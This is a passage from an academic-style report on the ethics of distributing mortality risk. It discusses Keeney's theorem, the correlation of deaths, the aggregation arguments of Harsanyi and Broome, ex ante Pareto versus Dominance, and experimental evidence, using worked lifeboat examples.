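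Risk-weighting produces catastrophe aversion only when r applies to the group's total. If r applies to each passenger's own prospect, that prospect is worth 25 + ¼ × 56 = 39 under the draw, the rafts and the lifeboat. Any way of combining the four passengers' values then ranks the three policies equally. So a society can be very cautious on behalf of each of its members and still be indifferent to whether they die together.

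### Why equal risks conflict with avoiding disasters

Risk equity is a preference for making people's chances of death more equal when the sum of those chances stays the same. More exactly, if Ann is in more danger than Bob, it is better to lower her chance of death and raise his by the same amount, as long as this doesn't leave him in more danger than her. Keeney proved that risk equity conflicts with catastrophe aversion.

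Suppose Ann and Bob face independent chances of death p₁ and p₂, whose sum is s. Both die with probability p₁p₂, exactly one dies with probability s − 2p₁p₂, and neither dies with probability 1 − s + p₁p₂. The expected value is therefore

(1 − s + p₁p₂)v(0) + (s − 2p₁p₂)v(1) + p₁p₂v(2),

which can be rearranged as

(1 − s)v(0) + s·v(1) + p₁p₂[v(0) − 2v(1) + v(2)].

Only the product p₁p₂ changes when risk moves between Ann and Bob. For a fixed sum, the product grows as the two chances get closer. So making the risks more equal is an improvement exactly when the bracket is positive, which requires v to be convex. Catastrophe aversion, however, requires the bracket to be negative.

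The same argument works in a larger group. If k other people die, v(k), v(k + 1) and v(k + 2) replace v(0), v(1) and v(2). Since any number of the others might be certain to die and the rest certain to live, a preference for equal risks must hold at every k, so v must be convex throughout. Bernard and colleagues note that statisticians had similar results in the 1950s and 1960s.

For example, suppose Ann's raft has an 80% chance of sinking and Bob's has a 20% chance. They both die with probability 0.16. If the skipper moves some sound timber from Bob's raft to Ann's, so that each has a 50% chance, they both die with probability 0.25. The chance that neither dies rises by the same amount.

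Because of this conflict, catastrophe aversion has the unwelcome implication that protecting a safer person can take priority over protecting someone in greater danger. Imagine that the skipper has one patch, which would lower either raft's chance of sinking by one percentage point. Ann is in much greater danger than Bob, so if Bob died, Ann would usually die too, but if Ann died, Bob would usually survive. If we measure social value by the square root of the couple's total well-being, a first death lowers it by 2.43 and a second by 3.22. The patch would therefore raise expected social value by 0.026 on Ann's raft and 0.031 on Bob's, so Bob should get it. Adler and colleagues prove that the safer person takes priority under any concave h when risks are independent and people are otherwise alike.

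### What Keeney's theorem assumes

The theorem doesn't rule out consistently wanting both equal risks and fewer disasters, because it assumes that the value of a policy is the expected value of some function of the number of deaths. Such a function doesn't directly depend on each person's chance of dying, so it can favour equal risks only through their effect on the death toll. When risks are independent, equalising them makes the toll more variable.

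*Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk* illustrates Keeney's result with a case that depends entirely on this assumption. One option is certain to kill one of N people, not yet identified. The other exposes all N people to independent 1/N risks of death. Keeney argues that risk equity favours the independent risks, while catastrophe aversion favours the certain death. But if everyone is equally likely to be the one who dies, each person's chance of death is 1/N under both options, so someone who values equal chances for their own sake has no reason to prefer either.

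Planners can avoid the contradiction by directly considering each person's chance of dying. In *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks*, Keeney and Winkler (1985) combine the number of deaths, the equity of people's risks, and the equity of the eventual deaths. A simpler penalty adds the expected square of the death toll to the square of the gap between Ann's and Bob's chances of dying.

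| | Chance that both die | Expected squared toll | Squared gap in risk | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent risks of 80% and 20% | 0.16 | 1.32 | 0.36 | 1.68 |
| Independent risks of 50% each | 0.25 | 1.50 | 0 | 1.50 |
| Common fate, 50% each | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Draw for one safe seat | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

This planner prefers equal risks to unequal ones when risks are independent, and prefers a less spread-out toll when everyone's risk stays the same. These preferences are consistent. The remaining conflict is a practical trade-off, because equalising the independent risks raises the expected squared toll by 0.18, and the planner has to judge whether the gain in equity is worth that increase.

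Adler and colleagues describe cost-benefit analysis and ex ante prioritarianism as "catastrophe-prone" when risks are independent, because both rank more equal risks higher. The term is misleading if it suggests that these methods favor disasters. If each person's risk stays the same, neither method's ranking depends on how much the number of deaths could vary. The greater chance of several deaths is a side effect of protecting the people most at risk.

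### When risks are not independent

The last row of the table has the lowest penalty on both counts. This would be impossible under Keeney's theorem if the risks had to be independent. Ann and Bob draw lots for one safe seat, so they have equal chances, but their fates are negatively correlated because exactly one of them dies.

Bernard and colleagues work out when the conflict remains. In their example, the first person has a 1/2 chance of death, the second has a 1/4 chance, and the two risks are independent. A policy changes both chances to 3/8. The spread of the death toll then depends on how correlated the two risks are under the policy.

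| | Neither dies | One dies | Both die | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original risks | 24/64 | 32/64 | 8/64 | 0 |
| Equal risks, independent | 25/64 | 30/64 | 9/64 | 0 |
| Equal risks, slight negative correlation | 24/64 | 32/64 | 8/64 | −0.07 |
| Equal risks, strong negative correlation | 16/64 | 48/64 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Equal risks, common fate | 40/64 | 0 | 24/64 | 1 |

For two people with a fixed number of expected deaths, the death toll becomes more spread out exactly when the chance that both die rises. In this example, that chance was 8/64 with unequal risks, and it would be 9/64 if each person had an independent risk of 3/8. Keeping it at 8/64 with the equal risks would require a correlation of (8/64 − 9/64) ÷ (15/64), or −1/15. If the correlation is lower than that, equalizing the risks also makes the toll less spread out.

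Bernard and colleagues prove that there is always a conflict if the correlation stays the same or rises. Even a large fall in correlation may not prevent the conflict, because the range of possible correlations depends on people's individual risks. If Ann is certain to die and Bob is certain to live, exactly one death is guaranteed. A draw between them can make their chances equal, but it can't reduce the spread of the death toll, which is already zero.

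A policy can also increase correlation for purely technical reasons while making risks more equal. Bernard and colleagues suggest that a better navigation system for cars might even out drivers' risks by making up for differences in skill. But a software fault could then cause crashes in all the cars on the same day.

In a larger group, the theorem can fail even if every pair of risks is uncorrelated. In another example from the same paper, three people have chances of death of 3/4, 1/4 and 1/2, and a policy changes the first two to 1/2 each. Every pair of risks is uncorrelated both before and after the policy.

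| Number of deaths | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/16 | 4/16 |
| 1 | 8/16 | 0 |
| 2 | 5/16 | 12/16 |
| 3 | 2/16 | 0 |

The variance of the toll rises from 5/8 to 3/4, so a planner who penalises the squared toll will think the policy makes disasters worse. But the policy also removes the possibility that all three people die, so a planner who cares only about that worst case will welcome it. Both planners' functions are concave in the death toll, though the second's is flat until the third death. Keeney's theorem fails here because the three risks are not fully independent, even though each pair is.

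The theorem extends to larger groups if the policy leaves unchanged everyone else's risks and how those risks relate to Ann's and Bob's. If the policy can change how the others' risks are related to one another, that change may outweigh anything that happens to Ann and Bob. For example, a regulator who makes two villages equally safe but also connects a hundred others to the same dam has to consider how the dam links those hundred villages' risks.

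Individual and collective concerns are also easier to reconcile when risks are independent. *Evaluating life or death prospects* (Bovens and Fleurbaey, 2012) studies cases in which each person either lives or dies, beginning with two people and independent risks. It finds more ways to respect ex ante and ex post objectives together than there are in general. One reason is that, when risks are independent, lowering Ann's chance of death can't make anyone else more likely to die or change which of the others die together. Any function that falls with each further death will therefore count it as an improvement, whether the function is concave, convex or linear. This agreement can fail when risks are correlated. The lifeboat with a 45% chance of sinking lowers all four passengers' chances of death, but catastrophe-averse utilitarianism rejects it because it also ties their fates together.

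### Dying alone and dying in company

A planner who considers each person's chance of death and the distribution of the death toll will account for everything discussed so far in this section. Fishburn and Straffin (1989), in *Equity Considerations in Public Risks Evaluation*, identified the assumption behind using only these two kinds of information. Gajdos and colleagues argue that these leave out an important consideration, how many people each victim dies with.

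They illustrate this with a second sinking boat. The passengers are Ann, Bob, Cleo, Dan and Eve. Ann is too heavy to join a full lifeboat, and only Dan and Eve are small enough for its middle seats. The skipper can tell Ann to swim and put the others in the lifeboat, which may then break in front of or behind the middle seats, drowning Dan, Eve and either Bob or Cleo. Or he can tell Bob and Cleo to swim and put Ann, Dan and Eve in the lifeboat, which may sink. The probabilities are as follows.

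| Who dies | Ann swims | Bob and Cleo swim |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Ann alone | 1/4 | 0 |
| Bob alone | 0 | 1/8 |
| Cleo alone | 0 | 1/8 |
| Ann, Dan and Eve | 0 | 1/4 |
| Bob, Dan and Eve | 1/8 | 0 |
| Cleo, Dan and Eve | 1/8 | 0 |

Under both options, Ann, Dan and Eve each have a 1/4 chance of death, and Bob and Cleo each have a 1/8 chance. Both options also have a 1/2 chance of no deaths, a 1/4 chance of one death and a 1/4 chance of three. But if Ann swims, she is the only one who might die alone. If Bob and Cleo swim, either of them might die alone, and Ann can only die with Dan and Eve.

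Fishburn and Straffin's condition treats the two options as equally good. Under this condition, a policy stays equally good when two people, or two groups of the same size, exchange the people they would die with. For example, when Ann swims, we can move a probability of 1/8 from "Ann alone" to "Cleo alone", and the same probability from "Cleo, Dan and Eve" to "Ann, Dan and Eve". This changes neither anyone's chance of death nor the distribution of the death toll, so the condition counts it as neutral. A similar exchange between Ann and Bob then produces the second option. Fishburn and Straffin prove that a complete, consistent and continuous ranking treats all such exchanges as neutral if and only if it ranks policies solely by individual chances of death and the distribution of the death toll.

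For thirty people, a planner needs 59 numbers instead of more than a billion. Gajdos and colleagues propose a weaker condition, which allows an exchange only when the two sets of companions are equally large. Ann and Cleo's exchange doesn't qualify, because one of them dies with no others and the other dies with two. Under the weaker condition, a planner needs each person's probability of dying with no others, exactly one other, exactly two others and so on. That takes 871 numbers for thirty people, which is still manageable.

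Gajdos and colleagues think it reasonable to prefer that Ann swims, because then fewer people risk dying alone. Their example shows that counting deaths leaves something out, but the preference is open to doubt. The chance that somebody dies alone is 1/4 either way. If Ann swims, she bears all of that risk, whereas the other option divides it between Bob and Cleo. Someone who favours sharing risks equally might well prefer to divide it.

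The formal model reaches its verdict by using a concave function f, which makes two people's 1/8 chances of a lonely death worse together than one person's 1/4 chance. If f is linear, society is indifferent, even if every passenger would hate to die alone. If f is convex, it is better for Bob and Cleo to swim.

We get a similar result by including loneliness in people's well-being. Suppose someone who dies alone has a well-being of 24 instead of 25. Utilitarianism and ex post prioritarianism still rank the options equally, because the expected number of lonely deaths is the same. Ex ante prioritarianism ranks Bob and Cleo swimming slightly higher, since they are safer than Ann to begin with. As with grief, all of these views can still satisfy Decomposability.

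Gajdos and colleagues' condition still does not depend on which people die together. On the original boat, it ranks the draw equal to the single coin toss between the two pairs, because under both, each passenger has a 1/2 chance of dying with exactly one other person. Fishburn and Straffin also identify a concern with how deaths are dispersed, and Gajdos and colleagues accept that society might want to spread deaths across families or neighbourhoods. A planner with that concern needs to know which people are likely to die together, and can't learn this from the number of deaths or the number of people who die with each victim.

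## What do Harsanyi's and Broome's arguments imply about correlation?

Egalitarians and catastrophe-averse planners disagree about whether the draw or the lifeboat is better, but they agree that it matters whether people live or die together. The best-known argument against this shared view comes from the economist John Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). The paper defends utilitarianism and isn't about disasters, but one of its premises implies that correlation is irrelevant.

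### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem has three premises:

- Each person ranks policies by expected utility. In other words, there are numbers for the possible outcomes, called utilities, such that the person prefers whichever policy has the higher average utility, weighted by probability.
- The social ranking has the same form, with utilities of its own.
- If everyone is indifferent between two policies, they are equally good for society. This is Pareto indifference.

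As Mongin (1994) puts the conclusion, the social utility u is then an affine function of the individual utilities:

u = a₁u₁ + … + aₙuₙ + b.

That is a weighted sum plus a constant. The premises allow negative weights, since a social ranking that always reversed Ann's preferences would satisfy all three. Harsanyi suggested in a footnote that one could add a stronger Pareto condition, under which a policy is better if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. This makes all the weights positive. If the ranking is also impartial and everyone's utility is on the same scale, the weights are equal.

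*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk 2025) proves the theorem with an example about sharing fruit, and the same steps work for the boat example. The proof follows the philosopher John Broome in replacing people's preferences with what is good for them. Suppose for now that expected well-being measures how good a prospect is for someone, which Broome calls Bernoulli's hypothesis. Let V be the social value of an outcome for Ann and Bob, on a scale where V is 0 if both die (well-being 25 each) and 1 if both survive unhurt (81 each). We want to find V(53, 67), the social value if both survive but the cold leaves Ann at 53 and Bob at 67.

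Start with the coin-toss test from Fishburn's theorem.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First policy | Ann 53, Bob 67 | Ann 25, Bob 25 |
| Second policy | Ann 53, Bob 25 | Ann 25, Bob 67 |

Ann and Bob each have the same prospect under both policies, so by Pareto indifference the policies are equally good. Because society ranks policies by expected utility, and V(25, 25) is 0, this means that

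V(53, 67) = V(53, 25) + V(25, 67).

The next step deals with Ann and Bob separately. Since 53 is halfway between 25 and 81, a certain 53 is exactly as good for Ann as an even chance of 25 or 81. If Bob has 25 in any case, Pareto indifference gives V(53, 25) = ½V(81, 25). Bob's 67 is three quarters of the way up the scale, so V(25, 67) = ¾V(25, 81). Therefore

V(53, 67) = ½V(81, 25) + ¾V(25, 81).

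The same steps work for any two levels, so V is always a weighted sum of how far up the scale Ann and Bob are. If the ranking is impartial, both weights are ½, and V(53, 67) is 0.625.

This proof assumes that every combination of levels is possible. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that Harsanyi's own proof relied on the same assumption without stating it. Other proofs don't need the assumption, but without it the weights may not be unique. For example, if Ann and Bob could only end up equally well off, nothing would determine how to divide their combined weight.

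### The step that rules out correlation

The first coin policy gives Ann and Bob the same luck, and the second gives them opposite luck. The first step therefore makes correlation irrelevant, and it needs only Decomposability, not full Pareto indifference. The second step compares different prospects with the same expected well-being. It doesn't involve correlation, because only one person's fate is uncertain at a time.

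Ex post prioritarians accept the first step but reject the second. If they value wellbeing by its square root, a certain 53 for Ann counts as about 7.28, while an even chance of 81 or 25 counts as 7 on average, so they think the certain 53 is better. They value one person's gamble differently from Harsanyi, but they agree with him that the correlation between two people's gambles doesn't matter.

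Pareto indifference is enough to make the draw, the rafts and the lifeboat equally good, because every passenger expects 53 under each. Ex ante prioritarianism also ranks the three equally, since it satisfies Pareto indifference even though it doesn't rank policies by expected social utility. Adding the premise that policies should be ranked by expected social utility implies that social utility is a sum of individual utilities. Rejecting only that premise therefore doesn't make correlation matter.

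A long-running dispute about the theorem doesn't affect what it implies about correlation. The economist Amartya Sen objected that the theorem doesn't establish utilitarianism, because the utilities that describe people's attitudes to risk may not measure their well-being. If a prospect's value for one person is the expected square root of their well-being, for example, the theorem yields a sum of square roots. This is the ex post prioritarian formula, but here the square root reflects caution about each person's own risks. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk accept Sen's point but think the theorem is still important, because it links the right attitude to risk to the right attitude to inequality. With the square-root values, the lifeboat is worth only 49 to each passenger, so the wreckage, which gives each of them 52 for certain, is better for everyone. But the draw and the rafts are also worth 49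 to each passenger, so they still tie with the lifeboat.

Relaxing the Pareto condition slightly lets correlation matter only to a limited degree. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that small violations of the condition still lead to a rule close to a weighted sum. If a social value function never differs from a sum of individual terms by more than ε, then the expected values of two policies can't differ by more than 2ε when each person has the same prospects under both. Under expected EDE prioritarianism, the lifeboat and the draw differ in value by 4 units, so any such sum must differ from the EDE by at least 2 units in some outcome.

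### The same result without expected utility

McCarthy and colleagues drop expected utility for both individuals and society, and use three axioms instead. Anteriority is their name for Decomposability. Reduction to Prospects covers policies under which everyone is certain to end up equally well off, and requires society to rank these policies as one would rank the prospects for a single person. Two-Stage Anonymity allows people to swap places in one part of a policy without making the policy better or worse. For example, if the policy depends on a coin toss, Ann and Cleo can swap positions on heads only.

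For the proof, suppose the skipper gives the seats to Ann and Bob. Two-Stage Anonymity, applied repeatedly, implies that this is as good as first shuffling the four passengers at random, which gives each of them an even chance of 81 or 25. Anteriority implies that the shuffled policy is as good as the lifeboat, which gives everyone the same prospect and always leaves them equal. We can convert any other policy into a shared gamble in the same way, and Reduction to Prospects then lets us compare the gambles by which is better for one person. A policy is therefore as good as its average prospect, the prospect of someone with an equal chance of being in each person's position.

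Another of Harsanyi's arguments for utilitarianism uses the same idea. He imagined an impartial observer who chooses between policies and has an equal chance of turning out to be anyone. On the boat, this observer has a 1/2 chance of death under all three policies, so has no reason to care about correlation. But the observer's chance of death is also 1/2 if Ann and Bob get the seats without a draw. Someone who finds that unfair should hesitate to use the observer's indifference as evidence about common fates.

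The three axioms also permit views that look egalitarian but ignore correlation. Suppose we value one person's prospect cautiously, by squaring probabilities as in the earlier example of Buchak's theory. An even chance of 81 or 25 is then worth 39, which is also the Gini score of an outcome with two survivors and two deaths. The scores match because, with four people, squaring probabilities produces exactly the Gini weights of 7/16, 5/16, 3/16 and 1/16. The resulting view ranks outcomes that are certain just as the Gini rule does, yet it gives the draw, the rafts and the lifeboat the same score of 39. McCarthy and colleagues show that any impartial ranking of outcomes that are certain, however egalitarian it looks, is compatible with their axioms. So we can't tell from such a ranking alone whether a view responds to correlation.

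However, this cautious view has serious problems. Suppose two policies depend on a coin toss. The first leaves all four passengers at 81 on heads, but two at 81 and two at 25 on tails. The second leaves all four at 81.1 on heads and all four at 39.1 on tails. The view ranks the second policy's outcome higher on heads, and also on tails, where it values the first policy's outcome at 39. Yet it scores the first policy higher overall, at 56.5 against 49.6. The view also violates Pareto indifference. Suppose the other three passengers are certain of 81. An even chance of 81 or 25 is exactly as good for Ann as a certain 39, yet the view ranks her gamble higher, by 67.9 to 62.6.

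*Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019), by the same three authors, keeps Harsanyi's reliance on Pareto but allows some options to be incomparable and some goods to be infinitely more valuable than others. Correlation still can't matter, because two policies that give each person the same prospect are equally good for that person on any of these views.

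### Broome's two kinds of separability

Broome's *Weighing Goods* (1991) gives a different argument for addition. The Oxford Uehiro Centre describes the book as being about goods located in three dimensions: time, people and states of nature. We can ignore time here because the boat figures already cover whole lives. The other two dimensions form a table with a column for each person and a row for each state, and Broome argues that both rows and columns are separable.

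Rows are separable if, whenever two policies have the same outcome in some state, their ranking doesn't depend on what that outcome is. Broome argues that rows are separable because only one state will occur, so what happens in one state can't combine with what would have happened in another to do good or harm. Columns are separable if, whenever someone fares the same under two policies in every state, the ranking doesn't depend on how that person fares. Column separability follows from what Broome calls the principle of personal good, which is ex ante Pareto stated in terms of people's good. If a choice affects only Ann, the better policy is the one that is better for Ann, whatever is in Bob's column.

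The two kinds of separability lead to an additive total because rows and columns overlap. Ann's well-being on heads belongs both to the heads row and to Ann's column. The economist W. M. Gorman proved that, under mild conditions, when two separable groups overlap, the total is a sum of separate terms for the overlap and the two remainders. Here these are Ann on heads, Bob on heads and Ann on tails. Repeating the argument across the table gives a sum with one term for each cell, so Bob's well-being on heads can't affect how much Ann's survival on heads matters.

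Separability of people is enough by itself to rule out sensitivity to correlation. Fleurbaey and Zuber's example of Ann and Bob showed that if it matters whether two people's luck coincides, then which option is better must sometimes depend on a person the choice doesn't affect.

| View | States separable | People separable | Ranking on the boat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | Yes | Yes | Tie |
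| Ex post prioritarianism | Yes | Yes | Tie |
| Ex ante prioritarianism | No | Yes | Tie |
| Ex ante rank-weighted view | No | No | Tie |
| Expected EDE prioritarianism | Yes | No | Lifeboat first |
| Catastrophe-averse utilitarianism | Yes | No | Draw first |

Separability of people guarantees indifference to correlation but isn't necessary for it. The ex ante rank-weighted view has neither kind of separability, yet it is indifferent to correlation because it depends only on each person's own prospect.

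### Unfairness as a harm to the person treated unfairly

Diamond's example of tossing a coin for a benefit is an objection to the separability of states. If tossing a coin is fairer than favouritism, it seems to matter what would have happened had the coin landed the other way. Broome answers that the example describes the outcomes incompletely. Dying after losing a fair draw is different from dying because the skipper gave the seats to his friends, since in the second case Cleo suffers unfairness as well as death. Once we include the unfairness in the outcome, each state contains everything that matters about it, and states can remain separable.

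Broome also holds that unfairness is bad for the person who suffers it, which keeps his answer consistent with the principle of personal good. If unfairness were instead an impersonal flaw in society, a policy could be worse without being worse for anyone. Suppose being denied a fair chance lowers a victim's well-being by 10. Giving the seats to Ann and Bob now leads to a total of 81 + 81 + 15 + 15 = 192, while the draw still leads to 212, so a utilitarian can prefer the draw.

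The same method can make a common fate matter. Suppose it is bad in itself for victims to be left to die while others are saved, and each victim's well-being falls by 14 for every survivor.

| | Draw | Rafts | Lifeboat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of survivors if Ann dies | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Ann's average well-being if she dies | −3 | 4 | 25 |
| Ann's expected well-being | 39 | 42.5 | 53 |
| Utilitarian score | 156 | 170 | 212 |

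Ann's prospects now differ, as in the cases of grief, so Decomposability doesn't require a tie. A plain utilitarian sum now ranks the lifeboat first and the draw last.

Ann's expected well-being in this table is 39, 42.5 and 53, the same as the scores from the ex post Gini view. Suppose we measure each person's well-being by adding up how far ahead of them all the better-off people are, dividing by the size of the population, and subtracting the result from the person's original well-being. Average well-being, measured this way, exactly equals the Gini score for any outcome. Someone who holds the ex post Gini view could therefore become a utilitarian without changing any of their judgements about policies.

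### Does this explain the judgement or relabel it?

That conversion is suspiciously easy. If each victim instead loses 14 for every other person who dies, Ann's expected well-being is 46 in the draw, 42.5 on the rafts and 32 on the lifeboat, so utilitarianism becomes catastrophe-averse. Each ranking comes from a claim about what is bad for the victims, not from adding up well-being, and that claim needs its own support.

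The claim affects what Ann should choose purely for her own sake, because a harm to her should count in such choices. On the first set of figures, a lifeboat with a 70% chance of sinking is worth 81 − 0.7 × 56 = 41.8 to Ann, while the draw is worth 39. So even if she cared nothing for the other passengers, Ann should choose a 70% chance of death over a 50% chance, just to avoid dying while others live. Few friends would advise her to do that. An egalitarian who thinks inequality is bad, but not bad for anyone in particular, avoids this conclusion and can hold that the draw is better for every passenger, including Ann, even though the lifeboat is better overall.

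A smaller harm is more plausible. If each victim lost only 1 for every survivor, the lifeboat would still rank first, but Ann should accept only about 1.8 extra percentage points of risk for it. Broome's approach can therefore explain a mild preference for a common fate, one that might break a tie, but it is much less convincing as an explanation of the large differences between the draw and the lifeboat on standard egalitarian views.

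Broome's theory of fairness also suggests that the harm is small. On that theory, fairness requires satisfying equal claims equally, and a lottery is the next best thing when there isn't enough for everyone. The passengers who lose the draw had the same chance as everyone else, so they have much less to complain about than Cleo does if the skipper favours his friends.

Fleurbaey accepts part of Broome's approach. He is willing to count having had a chance of winning in a person's well-being, because it is a fact about that one person. He is more doubtful about including a concern for the whole distribution. He argues that it remains unclear exactly how to do this, and that some simple ways merely reproduce ex post egalitarianism. The Gini calculation above is an example.

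Including such harms also weakens the argument for addition. The proof with Ann and Bob assumes that every combination of individual levels is possible. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk defend this assumption by arguing that ethical theory can consider cases that are merely logically possible. But if part of what is bad for Ann is that she dies while Bob lives, combining that harm with Bob's death is logically impossible. A defender of Broome could instead use the proofs that don't need this assumption. These still require lotteries over all the outcomes, including odd lotteries such as one that is certain to end with Ann having won a fair draw.

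### When every possible outcome is worse

Someone who cares about inequality but doesn't want to count it as part of each person's well-being faces a conflict between Dominance and ex ante Pareto. Adler shows this with two people, Lillian and Maya, and two equally likely states. The guarantee in his example is slightly below 50 for each person, and this report uses 49.

| | Heads | Tails | Expected well-being |
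|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble: Lillian | 70 | 30 | 50 |
| Gamble: Maya | 30 | 70 | 50 |
| Guarantee: Lillian | 49 | 49 | 49 |
| Guarantee: Maya | 49 | 49 | 49 |

Both women have higher expected well-being with the gamble, so ex ante Pareto ranks it above the guarantee. But the gamble always leaves one of them at 70 and the other at 30. The square roots of these levels sum to about 13.84, compared with 14 for the guarantee. A prioritarian therefore knows in advance that the guarantee will turn out better, so Dominance ranks it first. The same conflict arose with the draw and the wreckage.

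No rule that prefers an equal division of the same total can satisfy both ex ante Pareto and Dominance. Suppose one policy guarantees two people 50 each, while the other gives one person 70 and the other 30, with each equally likely to get the 70. Ex ante Pareto makes the policies equally good because each person's expectation is 50 either way. Dominance favours the guarantee because, on these views, 50 and 50 is better than 70 and 30 whoever gets the 70. The conflict arises for the Gini rule, leximin and every form of prioritarianism. Utilitarians avoid it because they don't think 70 and 30 is worse than 50 and 50.

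Fleurbaey gives a larger-scale example in which climate change will follow one of two scenarios. In one, people at extreme latitudes gain and people at low latitudes suffer, and in the other the reverse happens. Either way, the final distribution of well-being will be much worse than it would have been without climate change. But nobody knows which scenario will occur, and everyone's chance of gaining may be large enough that their expected well-being doesn't fall. An ex ante egalitarian must then judge climate change harmless, while knowing that they will judge it a catastrophe once they learn which scenario has occurred.

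Both examples depend on correlation. Suppose Lillian and Maya both had 70 on heads and 30 on tails. Their individual prospects would be the same as before, but Dominance would no longer favour the guarantee, because the gamble would be better for both of them on heads. Dominance applies to the original gamble only because one woman gets 70 whenever the other gets 30.

A view can satisfy Dominance without being sensitive to correlation. Ex post prioritarianism satisfies Dominance and ranks the shared gamble and the opposed gamble equally, both below the guarantee. Rank-weighted views, however, are sensitive to correlation. In Bovens's example, whether a transfer between two people raises the score depends on how well off a third person is. If a coin decides both how well off the third person is and whether the transfer happens, the score can depend on how those two outcomes are correlated.

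| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Policy A: well-being | 100, 50, 0 | 84, 54, 75 |
| Policy A: score | 27.8 | 64.3 |
| Policy B: well-being | 84, 54, 0 | 100, 50, 75 |
| Policy B: score | 27.3 | 63.9 |

Each person has the same prospect under A and B, so Decomposability implies that the policies are equally good. But A has a better outcome than B whether the coin lands heads or tails, so Fleurbaey's version of Dominance implies that A is better. We can build the same kind of example for any view on which an unaffected person can change the ranking of certain outcomes, so any such view must either be sensitive to correlation or violate Dominance. The cautious view built from squared probabilities violates Dominance, which is why it could rank a policy higher even though its outcome was worse on both heads and tails.

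### Is ex ante Pareto worth keeping?

Adler would give up ex ante Pareto, though he says this is probably a minority position among people who work on these functions. He thinks a consequentialist can hardly reject Dominance. If a planner knew the exact outcome of each of two policies, a consequentialist would tell her to choose the policy with the better outcome. In the case of Lillian and Maya, she already knows which policy that is. The only thing she doesn't know is who will end up with 30, and it would be arbitrary to change her choice for that reason.

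Adler also thinks that ex ante Pareto gets its appeal from the Pareto principle for certain outcomes, which is compelling because nobody loses when it applies. But someone is sure to lose from the gamble, since either Lillian or Maya will have 30 instead of 49. Adler adds a case in which Ariella, Brianna and Caleb can each have 50 for certain, or can have 70, 50 and 30, with chance deciding who gets which. The expected value for each person is 50 either way. A prioritarian planner doesn't know who would lose from the second option, but she knows that the loss would outweigh the gain.

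Wlodek Rabinowicz recommends the same reply to Broome, who had argued that his addition theorem rules out prioritarianism because, together with Bernoulli's hypothesis, it makes overall good a sum of untransformed well-being. In *Prioritarianism for prospects*, Rabinowicz advises prioritarians to keep Bernoulli's hypothesis and reject the principle of personal good where the outcome is uncertain, though they can still accept the principle for outcomes.

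Harsanyi regarded the Pareto condition as an expression of individualism. Without it, as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk quote him, social judgements might serve "the separate interests of a superindividual state". This is a fair challenge to a planner who refuses a gamble that is better for both Lillian and Maya, because she has to say on whose behalf she refuses it. She can answer that she does so for whichever of them would have ended up with 30, since that person exists and would be glad of the refusal. She can't give this answer about the lifeboat, because everyone on it may gain. Fleurbaey thinks that overriding people's prospects there is extreme and hard to justify. The case of Lillian and Maya is therefore a good reason to reject ex ante Pareto when a policy is sure to create losers, but a much weaker one when people share a single fate.

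Adler's broader complaint is that ex ante Pareto is "infected by uncertainty" because it can apply even when we know that people will not be equally well off under the two policies. But this objection would also count against Decomposability, which Adler accepts. If Ann lives on heads under one policy and on tails under another, she is sure to be better off under one of them, however the coin lands. Decomposability still makes the policies equally good when nobody else is affected, and surely that is right. The case of Lillian and Maya counts against ex ante Pareto because we know the outcome will be worse, which we don't know when comparing the draw with the lifeboat.

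Some egalitarians would rather keep ex ante Pareto and give up Dominance. Fleurbaey recounts a well-known difficulty for them, which also arises in the boat example. Ex ante prioritarianism ranks the draw above any fixed allocation of the seats. Once Ann and Bob have won, giving them the seats is a fixed allocation, so it ranks below holding another draw, and the same is true after every later draw. The economists Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal reply that later decisions can take account of the chances people have already had, so one draw is enough. This reply avoids the endless draws but doesn't address the case of Lillian and Maya, who face only one toss.

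Another possible defense of ex ante Pareto, an appeal to the long run, does not apply to Adler's example. The numbers there measure whole lives, so whoever gets 30 has no later round in which to recover. If the two women faced such choices often, with a fresh toss each time, both would probably do better by always gambling. That is a good reason to follow expected values for small everyday risks, where later luck can make up for earlier losses.

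Utilitarianism satisfies both conditions, and Adler acknowledges that many will count this as an argument against prioritarianism. He replies that utilitarians avoid the conflict only by being indifferent to how well-being is distributed.

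## What do people prefer when they are asked?

Many of the arguments so far rest on a judgement about a case, such as whether it is better for four people to risk drowning together or for two of them to drown for certain. Since about 1980, researchers have put similar cases to students, officials and the general public. Most of their questions vary how the deaths cluster while keeping the expected number of deaths the same. Only the questions that also keep each person's chance of death the same isolate correlation, and only some do this. In the rest, people may be responding to who is at risk.

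### When everyone's risk stays the same

For the 1982 technical note *Equity and Public Risk*, Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott asked people to compare two options for a group of 100. In one, exactly one member is certain to die, but nobody yet knows who. In the other, all 100 face independent 1/100 risks, so there is a 37% chance that nobody dies and a 26% chance that two or more people do. Of 118 people, 100 chose the option with one certain death, as catastrophe aversion predicts. If the victim is equally likely to be anyone, this is the same kind of choice as the one between the draw and the rafts, but for a larger group.

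*Equity in Social Risk* (Keller and Sarin, 1988) found the opposite. According to Rheinberger and Treich, 42 of its 53 subjects preferred the independent risks. Both samples are small, but chance can't explain the difference between 85% one way and 79% the other. The answers must depend heavily on how the question is worded or who is answering.

These questions also show which option people prefer, but not how strongly they prefer it. On the views discussed earlier, the preference should be very weak. With the well-being figures from the boat example, expected EDE prioritarianism favours the independent risks and catastrophe-averse utilitarianism favours the certain death. In both cases, adding about a 0.2% chance of one more death to the favoured option would cancel the preference.

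Keller and Sarin's question about miners trapped in two separate places offers a much starker contrast. Rescuers can try to reach both places, with an even chance of saving everyone or losing everyone, or they can pick one place at random and save everybody there. Each miner has a 1/2 chance of death under either plan, as in the choice between the lifeboat and the single coin toss between the two pairs of passengers. Most subjects chose the plan under which the miners all live or all die.

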